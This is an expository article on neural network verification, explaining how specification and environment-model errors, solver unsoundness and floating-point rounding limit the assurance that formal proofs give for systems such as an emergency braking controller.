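# Specification and environment-model error in neural network guarantees

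## What a neural network guarantee says and what it assumes

Neural network verification uses mathematical proof to establish how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a chosen set. It belongs to formal methods, the field of computer science that proves statements about programs and circuits. A neural network is a function that takes a list of numbers, such as pixel values or a distance and a speed, and returns another list, such as a score for each kind of object or a command to the brakes. It computes the output in layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function, most often the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which replaces negative numbers with zero. Training sets the weights from data. The usual way to check the trained network is to run it on many examples, whereas a verifier covers a whole region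 of inputs at once. Liu, Strong and colleagues (2019), in *Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, point out that the possible inputs are effectively infinite in number, so a network that does well on a large sample may still fail elsewhere.

A neural network verifier proves a theorem about a function. Whether a car stops in time depends on the car, the road, the sensor and any obstacle, and the theorem applies to that situation only as far as its terms match it. A guarantee can mislead in two ways. Solver error is a wrong or needlessly weak answer that the verifier produces because of loose bounds or rounding. Modelling error is any difference between the statement the verifier proves and the real situation it represents.

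### The statement and the verdict

The standard statement has one form: for all x in X, the output f(x) satisfies P. Here f is the network, X is the input region, meaning the set of inputs over which the claim is made, and P is a condition on the output. The whole statement, region and condition together, is the property. Liu and colleagues write the condition as membership in an output set Y:

x ∈ X ⇒ f(x) ∈ Y

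A common example is local robustness. For a picture x₀ that the network labels correctly, X contains every picture whose pixels each differ from those of x₀ by at most some small ε, and Y contains every output in which the right label scores higher than all the others. A proof then shows that no change of that size would flip the label. According to Albarghouthi's *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021), robustness is the most-studied property of networks, partly because it is so generic. It can be stated without defining the things the network recognises. A factorial program can be checked against a mathematical definition, but nobody has such a definition for recognising cats or translating English into Hindi, which is why Albarghouthi calls a proof of full correctness unrealistic and turns to partial properties.

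In practice, a verifier receives two files and a time limit. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes how this works in the field's annual contest. One file contains the network in ONNX, a standard format for trained networks, and the other contains the property in VNN-LIB, a small logical language. The property file describes a counterexample, which is an input inside the region for which the network's output breaks the condition. If the verifier shows that no such input exists, the property holds. If it finds one, it returns the input, and the organisers run the network on it to check. A tool may also give up or run out of time. A correct verdict earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 150, and no verdict earns nothing. This scoring creates a strong incentive to be right about the file as given, but whoever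 proposed the benchmark decides what the file contains.

Until recently, even the mathematical meaning of such a file was imprecise. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) criticized VNN-LIB for having no formal syntax or semantics, and ONNX for having no formal semantics. *VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026) provides precise syntax, typing rules and semantics for the property language. This gives the file a definite mathematical meaning, but no file format can establish that the mathematics correctly describes a real road.

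A *sound* verifier never reports a false property as proved. An *exact* verifier, usually called complete in the literature, is sound and, given enough time, proves every true property and finds a counterexample to every false one. An *incomplete* verifier is also sound, but it bounds the outputs loosely and may answer "unknown" for a true property. In the scheme of Liu and colleagues, an incomplete method may also return "violated" for a property that holds, because its overestimate of the outputs extends outside Y. Without a concrete counterexample, that verdict amounts to "unknown". These definitions all compare a verdict with the truth of the property as written.

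The methods differ in practice in how they treat the ReLUs. Each ReLU is either on, passing its input through, or off, returning zero. For any fixed choice of these states the network is a linear function, which is easy to check. Exact methods account for every choice that can occur. A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver treats the states as logical alternatives and searches through them, solving linear inequalities as it goes. Mixed-integer programming gives each uncertain ReLU a variable that can only be 0 or 1 and passes the whole problem to an optimiser. Branch-and-bound splits the region, or the set of ReLU states, into pieces, bounds the output on each piece, and splits again wherever the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds. Bound propagation passes the whole region through the network layer by layer without searching, keeping only bounds on each value. This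 is fast and sound but loses track of which values can occur together. Tools now combine these techniques. For example, α,β-CROWN, which Ladner and colleagues list in first place for 2026, runs bound propagation inside a branch-and-bound search and adds mixed-integer programming for smaller networks.

### A braking example

An invented network makes this concrete. It maps a measured distance d to the obstacle ahead, in metres, and a measured speed v, in metres per second, to a brake command u between 0 (no braking) and 1 (full braking). Its property is:

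for all d from 0 to 20 and all v from 10 to 15, u ≥ 0.5

Suppose that on this region the network computes

u = 0.95 − 0.03·ReLU(d) + 0.02·ReLU(d − 10) + 0.01·ReLU(v − 10)

Interval arithmetic, the simplest form of bound propagation, gives ranges of 0 to 20, 0 to 10 and 0 to 5 for the three ReLU terms. The lowest output compatible with those ranges is 0.95 − 0.6 = 0.35, which is below the threshold, so the verifier returns "unknown". The bound is too low because it combines ReLU(d) = 20, which requires d = 20, with ReLU(d − 10) = 0, which requires d to be at most 10.

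An exact method considers the two cases separately. Up to 10 m, the middle ReLU is off and the output never falls below 0.65. Beyond 10 m, it is on, the formula becomes 0.75 − 0.01d + 0.01(v − 10), and the minimum is 0.55, at 20 m and 10 m/s, so the property holds. The number of cases can double with each uncertain ReLU, reaching 2ᵏ for k of them, which makes exact verification computationally demanding. A more refined incomplete method also proves the property here. ReLU(d − 10) is never less than d − 10, and substituting that linear bound gives a lower bound of 0.55 on the output without a case split.

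The gap between 0.35 and 0.55 is solver error in its mild form, a needlessly weak answer. More computation removes it.

### System, environment and property

In *Sciduction*, Seshia (2012) describes formal verification as having three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and a property Φ. The verifier decides whether S, running together with E, satisfies Φ. Writing E down makes explicit the assumptions under which the proof holds (Wing, *Trustworthy AI*, 2020). E might model the operating system when S is the code of a device driver, and when S is a controller, E models the surroundings that react to its commands.

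Measured against this scheme, the standard statement about a network has S = f and hardly any E. All that is left of the environment is the region X. A braking car needs much more. Let sₜ be the true state of the world at time step t, including the real distance and the real speed. Then

xₜ = h(sₜ),  uₜ = f(xₜ),  sₜ₊₁ = g(sₜ, uₜ)

The function h is the *sensor model*, which describes mathematically how the state of the world becomes the network's input. The function g is the *plant model*, the equations of motion for the car and its surroundings ("plant" is the control engineer's word for the machine under control). The *operating domain* is the range of conditions, such as speed, weather and road type, for which engineers design the system. The sensor model, plant model and assumed operating domain together make up the *environment model*. The network, sensor and plant acting on one another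 over time form a *closed loop*, which Liu and colleagues explicitly exclude from their survey.

With a closed loop in hand, the property can be about collisions. Seshia, Desai and colleagues, in *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks*, write the goal of an automatic emergency braking system as

G [car moving ⇒ distance(car, object) > Δ]

where G means "at all times" and Δ is a minimum safe distance. The braking property above mentions neither time nor collisions. It stands in for a requirement of this kind, and the substitution rests on choices that a person made, or left unmade, before the solver started.

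| What a person supplies | In the braking property | What has to be true for the proof to matter |
|---|---|---|
| Input region | Readings of 0 to 20 m and 10 to 15 m/s | Every situation that calls for braking produces readings inside this rectangle |
| Sensor model | None; readings stand in for the truth | The sensor detects the obstacle and reports its distance without offset or delay |
| Plant model | None | A command of 0.5 slows the car enough, and soon enough |
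| Operating domain | None | Road grip, slope, load and brake wear stay within what the designer had in mind |
| Property (its output condition) | A command of at least 0.5 | Half braking is sufficient, and braking is the right response |

The missing plant model alone means that the guarantee does not rule out a crash. Suppose full braking slows the car by 8 m/s² and a command of 0.5 gives half of that. From 15 m/s, the car then needs 15² / (2 × 4), or about 28 m, to stop. A network that always commands exactly 0.5 satisfies the property, but a car that starts braking 20 m from a stationary obstacle still hits it at about 8 m/s. Even full braking takes about 14 m, so no command can prevent a crash from some states in the region, such as 5 m from the obstacle at 15 m/s.

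Sensor error can also make the theorem inapplicable. If the sensor reads 3 m too long, an obstacle 18 m away produces a reading of 21 m, which lies outside the region, so the theorem puts no limit on the command. A network that commands full braking for every input satisfies the property but makes the car useless. Verification researchers call a property *vacuous* when its proof succeeds for a reason unrelated to what the property was meant to establish, and a constant output comes close to that.

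These failures occurred because the statement being verified was too weak, not because the verifier made a mistake. Interval arithmetic, the linear bound and the case split were all applied to that same statement.

### Specification and environment modelling as problems of their own

Verification had this difficulty before it was applied to learned components. In *Sciduction*, Seshia observed that specifications are rarely complete, and that deciding when verification is finished often comes down to asking "have we written enough properties (and the right ones)?" He also noted that engineers usually build the environment model by hand, and that a wrong model lets bugs through. For proofs about software timing, a model of even a relatively simple microcontroller could take several months to build. In his view, better solvers partly address computational cost but are not enough on their own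 to extend the reach of formal methods.

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2016) extends the analysis to AI. The first two of its five challenges are environment modelling and formal specification, both listed separately from the challenge of building stronger computational engines. The reasons it gives are specific to systems that perceive and learn. A device driver interacts with its environment through a well-defined interface, but for a car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables a model should contain, let alone describe how they behave. A module that distinguishes humans from other objects has no obvious specification, since a formal one would have to define a human in terms of pixels.

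Modelling the environment is also a problem elsewhere in verification. *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems*, a 2018 survey, lists a robot's interaction with unstructured surroundings among the field's most prominent challenges, but finds that formal modelling of those surroundings had received limited attention. *Pareto-Rational Verification* (2022) notes that in some settings a faithful and sufficiently precise environment model may be difficult or even impossible to provide.

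For deep networks, the survey by Seshia, Desai and colleagues is the most direct treatment of the specification side. They thought that surprisingly little had appeared on the subject, given the growing interest in verification itself, and they collected the kinds of property then in use. Besides robustness and general input-output relations, these include:

- monotonicity: all else being equal, a loan applicant with a higher income should not fare worse;
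- semantic invariance: moving or rescaling a car within a picture should not change the answer "car";
- fairness, in several competing definitions;
- assumptions about the distribution from which the inputs come.

The survey argues that robustness has been useful for exposing the limits of networks but is not enough by itself, because only some misclassifications matter to the system. It prefers to define robustness over scenes. If s describes the cars, pedestrians and road, and R(s) is the resulting image, then similar scenes s and s′ should give similar outputs f(R(s)) and f(R(s′)). This is a more meaningful requirement than one about pixels, and it cannot be stated without R, which is effectively a sensor model. The survey describes work on such scene descriptions as very preliminary.

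Both papers recommend specifying the whole system first. One can require that the car keep its distance from every object without defining a pedestrian. The proof then depends on the environment model E, because a guarantee about collisions in the closed loop is only as good as the sensor and plant models beneath it. A property of the network alone needs almost no environment model, but it implies little about collisions. Working backwards from the system to the network does not fully close the gap between these two kinds of property either. The survey reports deriving constraints from system-level requirements, but it treats them as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification for the network.

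A safety property proved for all behaviours of an approximate model also holds for the real car, however crude the model is, if the model allows everything the real sensor and car do. This requirement is called *conformance*. The traditional way to achieve it is to make E too permissive. In traffic, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry expect such a model to yield so many spurious bug reports that verification becomes useless in practice. A tighter model yields fewer but may exclude behaviour that really occurs. Either way, the case for conformance rests on measurement and engineering judgement, and any doubt about it becomes part of the *residual risk*, the chance of failure that remains once people have accepted the proof. An exact solver decides whether the stated property follows from the stated models, which leaves open what its exactness adds when the region, the sensor model, the plant model,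 the operating domain and the property are all approximate.

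## How solver error and modelling error contribute to residual risk

A short calculation shows which part of the residual risk a better solver can reduce. It is an illustration rather than a published result, though software assessors have long used a close relative of it. Take one run of the braking car, meaning one approach to an obstacle, after a verifier has returned "proved", and define two events:

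- A: every modelling assumption holds on this run. The readings fall inside the input region, the sensor and the car behave as their models allow, conditions stay within the operating domain, and the property is strong enough to prevent a collision.
- S: the verdict "proved" is true of the network as it runs on the car's computer.

S refers to the running network because computers round the results of arithmetic. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) points out that a deployed network's properties can differ significantly from those of the idealised network.

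If A and S both hold, the car cannot fail. Every failure therefore happens either when A is false or when A is true and S is false:

P(failure) = P(failure and not A) + P(failure and A and not S) ≤ P(not A) + P(A and not S)

The soundness of the verifier affects P(A and not S). Its completeness determines whether it finds a proof and how wide a region the proof covers, but affects neither probability on the right. If an exact verifier and an incomplete one are equally trustworthy and both return "proved" for the same property, the bound on the risk is the same. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, likewise counts an unsound tool among the hazards of formal verification, but not an incomplete one.

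The bound can be useless even with a perfect solver. Half braking cannot stop the car within 20 m from 15 m/s, so for the braking property, A is false on any run that starts at that speed and distance. If such runs are common, P(not A) is large and the proof gives little assurance. The bound can also be too pessimistic, since a broken assumption does not always cause a crash. Rushby reports that others found flaws in some of his formal specifications, and that none invalidated the theorems he had claimed.

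A published inequality related to the one above comes from Bev Littlewood, a software reliability specialist, who suggested that assessors treat critical software as "possibly perfect". Perfect software never fails, however long it operates, so it needs the right requirements as well as correct code. Rushby splits the probability of failure into the cases where the software is perfect and where it is imperfect. The perfect case contributes zero, so the probability of failure cannot exceed the probability of imperfection. The inequality above separates imperfection by cause.

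### One run and many runs

Doubts about A and S can accumulate differently as the car keeps driving. A verdict about this network is either true or false, and another run does not change that. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) likewise treats perfection as a property that a piece of software either has or lacks, so an assessor's probability of perfection expresses a degree of belief. However, the sensor may misjudge a distance by 3 m on one approach and not on the next.

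Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, give a formula that makes the difference visible. Let p be the probability that the software has no faults, and q the chance that faulty software fails on any one run. Then

P(no failure in n independent runs) = p + (1 − p)(1 − q)ⁿ

The result never drops below p, however large n becomes. If an assessor has a 1% doubt about S, false verdicts therefore contribute at most 1% to the chance of failure over the car's whole life. By contrast, if a modelling assumption has a 0.01% chance of breaking on each run, independently of other runs, the chance that it breaks at least once in 10,000 runs is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%.

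Some modelling errors are fixed too. A property that demands too little braking is wrong on every run, and so is a sensor model that omits a constant offset. A fixed error also affects every car with the same design, so a fleet can suffer the same failure repeatedly. Anyone evaluating the inequality has to choose a number of runs first and calculate both probabilities for that number.

### How a margin absorbs sensor error

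Completeness can still lower the risk indirectly, because a stronger proof lets the engineer assume less. Suppose the proof establishes u ≥ 0.5 + m throughout the region, where m is the *margin*, the surplus over what the property requires. Let L be a *Lipschitz constant* of the network, meaning that the output changes by at most L for each unit of change in the input. For a reading at a distance e from the nearest reading in the region, the output is then at least 0.5 + m − Le. This stays at or above 0.5 as long as

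e ≤ m/L

L has to be valid outside the region as well, since that is where the erroneous readings fall.

Researchers developed this argument for classifiers. *Sorting out Lipschitz function approximation* (2018) credits Tsuzuku and colleagues with using the margin m divided by the Lipschitz constant L as a guarantee of robustness. A classifier's margin is the correct label's score minus the highest score of any other label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026) gives the guaranteed radius as m/(L√2), where the √2 appears because a disturbance can lower the correct label's score and raise another label's at the same time. The brake command is a single number, so its guarantee does not need the √2.

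The braking network of the previous section has a margin of only 0.05, so this example uses a different network with the same property. Its lowest command on the region is 0.80, and L = 0.1 per metre of measured distance. An exact verifier proves the full margin of 0.30. An incomplete verifier proves only that the command is at least 0.72, a margin of 0.22. If the speed reading is correct, the tolerances for error in the measured distance are 0.30/0.1 = 3.0 m with the exact verifier and 0.22/0.1 = 2.2 m with the incomplete one.

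| Largest sensor error | Command guaranteed by the exact margin | Command guaranteed by the incomplete margin | Which proof suffices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 0.65 | 0.57 | Both |
| 2.5 m | 0.55 | 0.47 | Only the exact one |
| 4 m | 0.40 | 0.32 | Neither |

The exact verifier shows more about the car but does not make it any safer, because the network is the same in every cell. At 4 m the network may still brake hard enough, but neither proof guarantees this.

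With the incomplete proof, the engineer has to assume that the sensor error never exceeds 2.2 m. The exact proof raises this limit to 3.0 m, which reduces P(not A) by the probability of an error between those two figures. The size of the reduction depends on the sensor, and it is zero for a sensor that is always accurate to within 1.5 m. No error margin helps when the sensor misses the obstacle altogether, for instance because LiDAR pulses do not return.

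The Lipschitz constant matters as much as the margin. *Lipschitz Thinking* warns that a large margin implies nothing about robustness unless L is known and small, and that a network with a small L whose training ignored the margin yields guarantees that are correct but close to zero. In practice, engineers usually work with an upper bound on L. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) describes a method that derives this bound from the spectral norm of each layer's weight matrix, which is the most that the matrix can stretch a vector. Such a bound may be well above the true value. If the engineer knew only that L ≤ 0.2 for the network in the table, the exact margin would give a tolerance of 1.5 m, less than the incomplete margin gives with the correct constant.

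Verifying an enlarged region avoids the need for a Lipschitz constant. Suppose the sensor error is at most 5 m and the sensor never returns a negative distance. True distances of 0 to 20 m then produce readings of 0 to 25 m, so the engineer can verify the property over that whole range. For the network in the previous section, this gives a tolerance of 5 m. The margin argument gives only about 1.7 m, because it divides the margin of 0.05 by the network's steepest slope, 0.03 per metre. Beyond 10 m the slope is only 0.01 per metre, and the command reaches its minimum of exactly 0.5 at 25 m and 10 m/s, so the property holds on the enlarged region. The linear bound from the previous section, 0.75 − 0.01d, proves this without a case split.

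*Correctness Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) treats the general case. Each state of the world corresponds to a set of inputs that the network might receive, and the verifier bounds the network's error over all the inputs that can arise. The drawback is that a larger region leaves more ReLUs uncertain, so an exact search takes longer and an incomplete verifier is more likely to return "unknown". The engineer must also repeat the verification if the estimated sensor error grows beyond what the enlarged region covers, whereas a margin covers every error up to m/L. With both approaches, any doubt about the limit on the sensor error stays in P(not A).

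### Where the bugs lay in verified software

Conventional software provides evidence about where verified systems go wrong. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three programs that keep copies of data consistent across several servers. All three had machine-checked proofs. The researchers read the code and specifications, wrote test cases, and ran the servers under a fuzzer that duplicated and reordered network packets, interrupted disk writes and produced spurious operating-system errors. They checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others, and reported their findings to the developers.

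The researchers found 16 bugs, but none in the verified protocols, the complex rules that keep the servers in agreement. They had searched specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the work.

Eleven of the bugs were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk. The proofs rested on assumptions about how this layer behaves. Chapar's algorithm, for example, assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates over UDP, which can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old. Verdi truncated its old disk snapshot before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost data. Verdi could also crash in code generated from the verified source. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, a recursive function ran out of stack memory, which the proof had not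 modelled. Nine of the eleven shim-layer bugs made servers crash or hang.

Two bugs were in specifications. IronFleet's specification did not require each client request to take effect exactly once. The researchers changed seven lines to turn off the program's protection against duplicate requests, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers did not accept that this was a bug, because they did not understand the guarantee to include exactly-once execution. In a Chapar client program, an assertion repeated the condition of the branch that contained it, so the property was vacuous and could never fail.

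The other three faults were in the verification tools. The worst caused IronFleet's build tool to report success for any program, even one that asserted "false", whenever the underlying prover crashed. The prover did crash, because the distribution included incompatible libraries. These faults were in packaging, output parsing and error handling, not in logical reasoning.

Of the 16 bugs, 13 fall under "not A" in the inequality. The three tool bugs belong with the solver, though the incompatible libraries alone only prevented verification and could not make a false claim look proved. These counts are not probabilities. They come from three research prototypes, and Fonseca and colleagues excluded bugs in the verifier's core from the study, which weakens any inference from the absence of such bugs.

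The result about protocols is more informative. In a sample of 555 bug reports from four widely used unverified systems, the researchers found 12 protocol bugs, with at least one in each system. They caution against comparing totals, because the unverified systems are far larger and the methods differed, but they offer a plausible reason for the contrast. A verified component fails only if the programmer makes a mistake and a second mistake, in the specification or the verifier, hides it, while a single mistake is enough to cause a failure in the shim layer.

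Later work on other kinds of software fits this pattern. *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) reviews the bugs found in CompCert, a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness. None was in the verified parts, and most were in the last, unverified stage, which expands and prints assembly instructions. *Verifying Verified Code* (2021) re-examined C code from Amazon Web Services that had already passed verification and found non-trivial bugs in the specifications. One of its bug reports led to a large audit of related libraries.

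More recently, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (kirancodes.me, 2026) describes fuzzing an implementation of the compression library zlib verified in Lean, a proof assistant. According to a passage from the post quoted by jmason.ie (2026), 105 million executions produced no memory errors in the application code, and the two bugs that appeared were outside what the proofs covered. One was a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on.

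### The case for exact solving and the case for better models

Exact solving gives a definite verdict on whether a property holds, which *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) calls a "Boolean guarantee", in contrast to an approximate one. Its advantages are clearest when the property is false, because an engineer can run the counterexample through the network, see what goes wrong, and decide whether the network or the property needs to change. An "unknown" answer comes with no confirmed counterexample. It may be a false alarm, as it was with interval arithmetic in the braking example, and the engineer can waste time repairing something that works. When the property is true, exact solving proves it on regions where loose bounds fail, and it gives the largest margin the network actually has.

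*Make Sure You're Unsure* (2021), which deals with networks whose inputs or internal workings are random, reports that tighter bounds lead to much stronger guarantees. This supports using more precise solvers in general, but they need not be complete. The paper also warns that its guarantees "crucially depend" on an accurate model of the uncertainty, and that without one, users may overestimate how reliable the system is.

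The main objection to complete verification is the computing time it needs. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports that the problem is NP-complete for the most popular kinds of network and property, so every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. It also reports that networks with more than a few million neurons remain a challenge in practice. *Neural Network Verification using Residual Reasoning* (2022) addresses the poor scaling typical of sound and complete methods by replacing the network with a much smaller one whose correctness implies that of the original. If the smaller network fails the check, the verifier enlarges it and tries again, reusing information from the earlier attempt. Reducing the computation matters because completeness has no practical value when the verifier runs out of time before reaching an answer.

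Rushby is the most explicit advocate of putting the effort into the model. He ranks errors in formalization as the dominant concern, because a proof may be correct "but may not mean what we think it means". Second is incomplete analysis, meaning gaps between what the analysts formalized and what actually runs. Unsoundness in the verification system is "a distant third". For a system in which verified software backs up a conventional channel, he suggests a total probability of imperfection of 10⁻⁴ for the verified part, including about 10⁻⁵ for an unsound tool. On those figures, eliminating soundness errors in the tool would reduce the total by a tenth. Rushby excludes wrong requirements from this total because they undermine the whole safety case, although he thinks they are the main source of failure in safety-critical systems. In the inequality they count under "not A", so the solver's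 share is smaller still.

The ranking rests on Rushby's experience with theorem provers, and part of the evidence for it is now weaker. In 2009 he knew of no case where a false claim from a major verification system had been used elsewhere. In July 2026, someone published a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about whole numbers. Openwall (2026) reports that both the Lean kernel, the small core that checks every proof, and Nanoda, an independent checker, accepted it. Three days later, a researcher traced it to a bug in the kernel. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) then showed Lean apparently accepting a bogus proof of that theorem because of a bug in every stable version up to 4.33.1.

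Both proofs exploited a flaw in the checker. The CompCert review considers it unlikely that anyone would hit such a bug by accident, fail to notice, and believe a false theorem. That judgement concerns honest users, and Fonseca and colleagues had already noted that tool correctness matters more when the programmer is an adversary. Rounding errors in neural network verifiers can also produce a false proof without any ill intent. P(A and not S) may therefore be larger for these verifiers than Rushby's figures suggest.

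Even with a better proof, the specification may be wrong, and more testing will not necessarily reveal the error. Littlewood and Wright (2007), in *The Use of Multi-legged Arguments to Increase Confidence in Safety Claims*, study a safety case that combines a proof with statistical testing. The proof depends on the specification, and the tests depend on an oracle, the procedure that decides whether each result is correct. A reason to doubt the specification is also a reason to doubt the oracle, so the proof and the tests are less independent than they look.

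Littlewood and Rushby put numbers on the same problem for a safety system with two channels, such as a reactor protection system in which either channel can trigger a shutdown. One channel fails with probability P_A on a given demand, and the other, simple enough to verify thoroughly, is imperfect with probability P_B. C is the probability of an error common to both, such as a misread requirement. When C is small, the chance that the system fails on a demand is at most about

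C + P_A × P_B

The authors consider 10⁻⁴ plausible for both P_A and P_B, which gives a product of 10⁻⁸, but they doubt that assessors could justify a value much below 10⁻⁵ for C. Adding C = 10⁻⁵ to the product gives a total of 1.001 × 10⁻⁵. Making the verified channel ten times less likely to be imperfect lowers the total to 1.0001 × 10⁻⁵, while making a shared error ten times less likely lowers it to 1.01 × 10⁻⁶.

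## Errors in the solver and in the arithmetic of the running network

A loose bound can leave the engineer without an answer, as in the braking example, but it does not give false assurance. False assurance comes from a bug in the verifier, rounding in its calculations, or a difference between the network it analysed and the program on the car's computer. Only these errors contribute to P(A and not S) in the risk inequality.

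### What loose bounds cost

The 2026 competition allows a fairly direct comparison, because one entrant, SuperSimple, is a deliberately basic incomplete tool. It searches for a counterexample by following gradients, then runs bound propagation. α,β-CROWN adds a branch-and-bound search to the same bounding methods. Ladner and colleagues give these counts of proved properties:

| Benchmark | SuperSimple (incomplete) | α,β-CROWN (exact) |
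|---|---|---|
| Malware classifiers | 120 | 121 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 21 | 25 |
| Sentence classifiers | 161 | 418 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 54 | 139 |
| Approximated controllers | 14 | 59 |
| Larger image classifiers (TinyImageNet) | 0 | 139 |
| Whole regular track | 544 | 1,982 |

On the malware classifiers, searching gained one proof. Over the whole track, SuperSimple, the incomplete tool, proved about 27% as many properties as α,β-CROWN, the exact one. Hardware explains some of this gap, since α,β-CROWN had a graphics processor (GPU) and SuperSimple did not. Slow computation may partly explain why SuperSimple proved no properties on TinyImageNet. On ACAS Xu, loose bounds are the more likely reason. Those networks have only 300 neurons, and SuperSimple's successful proofs typically took less than 10 of the 116 seconds allowed.

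The two tools were much closer at finding counterexamples. SuperSimple found 1,007 and α,β-CROWN found 1,182. An engineer who mainly wants to find faults therefore loses less by using SuperSimple than one who needs proofs.

Exact tools have become much faster. Three of them settled all 186 ACAS Xu instances within the 116-second limit, whereas the original runs on these properties took from seconds to days, and some never finished. Exact tools still time out on some properties of larger networks. On six image classifiers trained to be easy to certify, α,β-CROWN reached no verdict within 1,000 seconds on 2,994 of 60,000 properties (5%), so its answer for those was also "unknown". For the worst of the six networks, the figure was 14%.

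### Rounding and the order of addition

A 64-bit floating-point number has 53 binary digits of precision, so just above 2⁵³ only even whole numbers have an exact representation. Under the usual rounding rule, adding 1 to 2⁵³ gives 2⁵³ again. The order of a sum can therefore change its result:

(2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ = 0, but (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1 = 1

In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, adding 1 to 2²⁴ gives 2²⁴ because the result is rounded, so the order of additions can change a sum. A neuron may add up hundreds of products, in an order that depends on the processor, the software library and the number of inputs processed together. On parallel hardware, the order can also vary from one run to the next.

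Numbers of ordinary size can produce the same effect. On the enlarged region from the previous section, the braking network only just meets its property, because its command at 25 m and 10 m/s is exactly 0.5, the lowest value the property allows. At that point the network adds 0.95, −0.75 and 0.3. In 64-bit arithmetic, adding them from left to right gives 0.49999999999999994, which violates the property, while adding 0.95 and 0.3 first gives exactly 0.5. The running network can therefore violate the property even though the theorem is true of the formula. The difference is too small for any brake to respond to.

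Rounding can also break other properties, such as monotonicity. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* gives the example of SoftSign, a function that some networks use in place of the ReLU. In exact arithmetic its output never falls as its input rises, but in a 32-bit implementation it sometimes does. A proof of monotonicity that relies on the exact function may therefore not hold for the running code.

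In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity treat the two objects separately. The theoretical network f(x; θ) is a function over the real numbers with weights θ. The deployed network r(x; θ, E) is what a computer produces in an environment E, which covers the number format, the rounding rule, the hardware, the software and the order of operations. (This E describes the computer, not the car's surroundings.) If the order can vary, r(x; θ, E) is a set containing every output that could occur. With the property arranged so that a non-negative output means success, the statement about the deployed network is:

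for all representable x in the input region, and all z in r(x; θ, E), z ≥ 0

Existing verifiers are designed to prove f(x; θ) ≥ 0 instead. Many of them round each lower bound down and each upper bound up, which guarantees that the interval contains the true value of f, but it may not contain r, the deployed network's output. Suppose the verifier evaluates (2⁵³ − 2⁵³) + 1. Every step is exact, so its interval contains only 1, the correct value of f. A deployment that computes (2⁵³ + 1) − 2⁵³ in double precision outputs 0, because 2⁵³ + 1 rounds to 2⁵³. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic would not help, because it would still bound f rather than r.

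Covering every possible order of addition seems to require a lot of computation. Szász and colleagues prove that simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always produce the lowest possible sum, and they conjecture that finding the worst order is NP-hard. In their experiments, specially built networks misled every verifier they tested. They also prove that if the deployment always uses one known order, interval arithmetic with the same order, precision and rounding rule bounds the deployed output.

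### Testing verifiers and checking their proofs

A false "proved" is hard to catch because nobody knows the right answer for difficult properties. *SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) describes a case from the 2023 competition. Marabou, a verifier based on SMT solving, reported every property in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-processing network, as proved. No other tool could find a counterexample. The results later turned out to be unsound because of problems in how Marabou used an external solver.

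The competition's scoring cannot rule out a repeat, because it counts a "proved" verdict as correct if no tool produces a valid counterexample. On the same benchmark in 2026, the tool ACT received credit for 200 proofs out of 200 and α,β-CROWN for 123, and again nobody found a counterexample. ACT's verdicts may all be right, but the scores do not establish that. Another entrant, SobolBox, estimates the range of outputs by sampling and optimisation, and its developer describes its "proved" verdicts as unsound. It still received full marks on two benchmarks, level with the best exact tools.

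Zhou and colleagues test verifiers on networks with planted counterexamples. They choose a random point inside the input region of a training example and train the network to misclassify that point while resisting the usual attacks nearby. They then discard any planted counterexample that a stronger attack can find. Regular examples make up the other half of the training set, so developers cannot assume that every property is false. A verifier that reports "proved" on a planted instance has a bug. Their benchmark, with 206 planted counterexamples in 26 networks, exposed bugs in the leading verifiers α,β-CROWN, Marabou and NeuralSAT.

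The 2026 competition included a version of this benchmark, along with 100 networks that encode logical formulas with known answers. In the regular track, eight of the thirteen tools received at least one penalty. NeuralSAT had 94, nnenum had 58 and α,β-CROWN had one. These totals include missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs. Agate, an unfinished tool with 955 penalties, had a last-minute bug in the code that writes out counterexamples.

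The penalties put an upper limit on the number of false proofs that the organisers detected. α,β-CROWN had at most one, compared with 1,982 proofs counted as correct (about 0.05%), and NeuralSAT had at most 94, compared with 1,639 (about 5%). Undetected false proofs would add to both figures, and an engineer's own network may not resemble any of the benchmarks.

A *proof certificate* lets anyone check a single verdict without trusting the verifier. For "violated", the counterexample is the certificate, because anyone can run it through the network. For "proved", the verifier records how it split the problem into cases and why each case is impossible. In the braking network, the case beyond 10 m has u = 0.75 − 0.01d + 0.01(v − 10). Multiplying both d ≤ 20 and v ≥ 10 by 0.01 and combining the results with this equation gives u ≥ 0.55, which contradicts u < 0.5. The certificate for this case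 needs only the two multipliers. The Farkas lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear inequalities is contradictory.

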